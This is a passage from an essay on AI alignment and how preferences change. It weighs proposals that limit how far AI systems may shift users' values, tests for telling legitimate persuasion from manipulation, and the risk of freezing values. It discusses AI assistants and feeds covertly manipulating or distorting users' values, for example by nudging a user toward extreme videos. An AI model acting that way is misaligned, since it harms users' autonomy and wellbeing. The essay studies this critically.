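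The reply is that people can agree on rules without agreeing on values. A Catholic and an atheist can both want a doctor who asks for consent, and may both want an assistant that doesn't secretly try to change their religious views. People can also debate and revise such rules in public, which they can't do with an incentive hidden in a reward model. Such agreement works best when the parties have similar power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their case as a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and nobody has yet shown that companies, users and governments would reach such agreements on fair terms.

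### Limits on how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the aim of making people's lives go better, but limit how a system may change them along the way. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and values. They then propose five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: the system shouldn't set the layers against one another, for example by feeding a want that undermines a commitment.
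- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person shouldn't wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
- *Bounded influence*: the person shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment*: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

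The third constraint is the most precise. If Δ(t) is the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences with the system and without it, then:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and every Δ(t) < δ

B is a total budget and δ is a limit at any one time. The nudge moves Jonas's rating of extreme videos by 15 points, so a δ of 5 would rule it out. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits distance, so it would also stop Jonas from moving 15 points over ten years. The budget is also strict, because it adds up the distance at every step. A small lasting change eventually uses up as much of it as a large brief one, so a love of music acquired from a good tutor would keep using it up for the rest of the period.

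Kanwal and Tran partly avoid this by letting the comparison vary. For a teaching system, the comparison might be with what a human tutor would have done. They also acknowledge that a comparison with doing nothing helps to prevent manipulation but wrongly protects existing preferences that involve addiction, discrimination or violence. If Jonas arrived already wanting to hurt airline staff, the constraint would limit how far the system could talk him out of it.

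Kanwal and Tran reply that their framework lets people examine such choices. It also allows stricter demands on more powerful systems, so a spelling checker needs less scrutiny than a companion chatbot. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the more an AI can shape preferences, the more its developers owe users disclosure, ways to contest and reverse its influence, and measures of well-being that don't depend on engagement. These demands are reasonable, but Kanwal and Tran leave others to settle the limits, the comparisons and the ways of measuring preferences, and they have not tested the framework on anyone.

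### A convert who is glad he converted

Each of these proposals has to separate changes an AI should respect from changes it should not cause. The distinction also matters for ordinary training. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving later choices more weight when a person has legitimately changed their mind, and using methods that tolerate noise when the person is only being inconsistent. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes from manipulation, and want researchers to study how people want their own preferences to change.

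The usual tests of a change in values are whether the person was informed, whether they reflected, whether anyone caused the change covertly, and whether they endorse it afterwards. Suppose a recruiter for an extremist group befriends Jonas after he loses his job, and tells him frankly what the group believes. A year later Jonas thinks airline staff deserve violence, and says he has never seen things so clearly.

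The *informed* test would catch many recruits, because extremist stories often contain falsehoods. But Jonas's airline may really have lied to him. Recruiters and chatbots can also mislead people with true facts. And facts alone can't settle whether someone deserves violence.

*Reflective.* Jonas has spent a year reading and arguing about the group's ideas, but among friends who admire agreement and look down on doubt. A stricter test could require him to have heard serious objections from people he trusted. That would be a better test, but many people who took up a religion or a charitable cause in like-minded company would also fail it.

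One test is that the change in values was *not covertly caused*. Jonas's change passes because the recruiter hid nothing. The test is better suited to catching a feed or chatbot with a hidden aim. Even there it needs care, because children absorb many of their parents' values without either side noticing.

*Endorsed afterwards.* L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Jonas easily passes this test, but he judges the change by the values it gave him. Manipulation fails the test if it leaves its victim with doubts but passes if it succeeds completely, so the test can't tell manipulation from learning.

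The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the harm. Sharma and colleagues used software to look for value distortion in conversations with Claude. Their instructions listed signs such as a user who later felt "talked into" a moral position or resented having deferred to the AI. The user also had to connect the regret to something the AI had said or done. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it can detect only people who regret the change, not those who are content with it.

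Regret is therefore better evidence than satisfaction. If Jonas left the group and said it had exploited him, that would count heavily against the way he joined, but his approval while he is still a member is little evidence for or against it.

Pettigrew has suggested a stricter test, in which the person must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Jonas fails this test because his earlier self would have been appalled. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as a more general version of the same idea. Both have the drawback that a man who despised immigrants and slowly came to like his immigrant neighbours would also fail, if his earlier self would have hated the thought.

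No single test gives the right answer in every case, but different tests fail in different cases. Jonas's change would look much worse if his new beliefs were false, he had heard no objections and his earlier self would have rejected the change. An assistant can decide what to help him with without settling whether his conversion was legitimate. It can refuse to help him hurt anyone, just as a case manager can try to prevent violence without trying to change a client's other beliefs.

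### When protection becomes a cage

If a developer tries to prevent manipulation by having an AI leave people's values as it finds them, this could also block legitimate changes, which *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* warns against.

The panel surveys showed lasting change in American attitudes to gay rights. An assistant that had learned its users' views in 2006, and chose news and arguments to suit them, could have slowed that change without saying anything false. Many of those users would never have noticed that any arguments were missing. If the developer then retrained the assistant on what users said they wanted, the new data would partly reflect what the old assistant had shown them.

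Protecting a person's current values can also keep the people who most need to change from changing. The UC Davis survey found that support for political violence can fall without any programme, so some extremists may already be leaving extremism. If Jonas started using his assistant at the height of his enthusiasm, and it defended the values he held then, it would work against his first doubts.

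One possible compromise is to keep only people's deepest values fixed and let the rest change, but this has two problems. People are often unsure which of their values are deepest. Keeping deep values fixed, including ideas about who matters, would also have blocked some changes that many now regard as moral progress, such as extending concern to people whom earlier generations had excluded.

It is usually better to make changes easy to notice and undo. After Lena's third flight, her travel assistant could ask whether she still wants it to put trains first, and let her change the setting back at any time. If it has misread her, correcting it takes about a minute. Asking works less well with Jonas, who will sincerely say that he wants more extreme videos. His limits have to come from rules that don't depend on his approval, but the values of the people who write those rules will change too.
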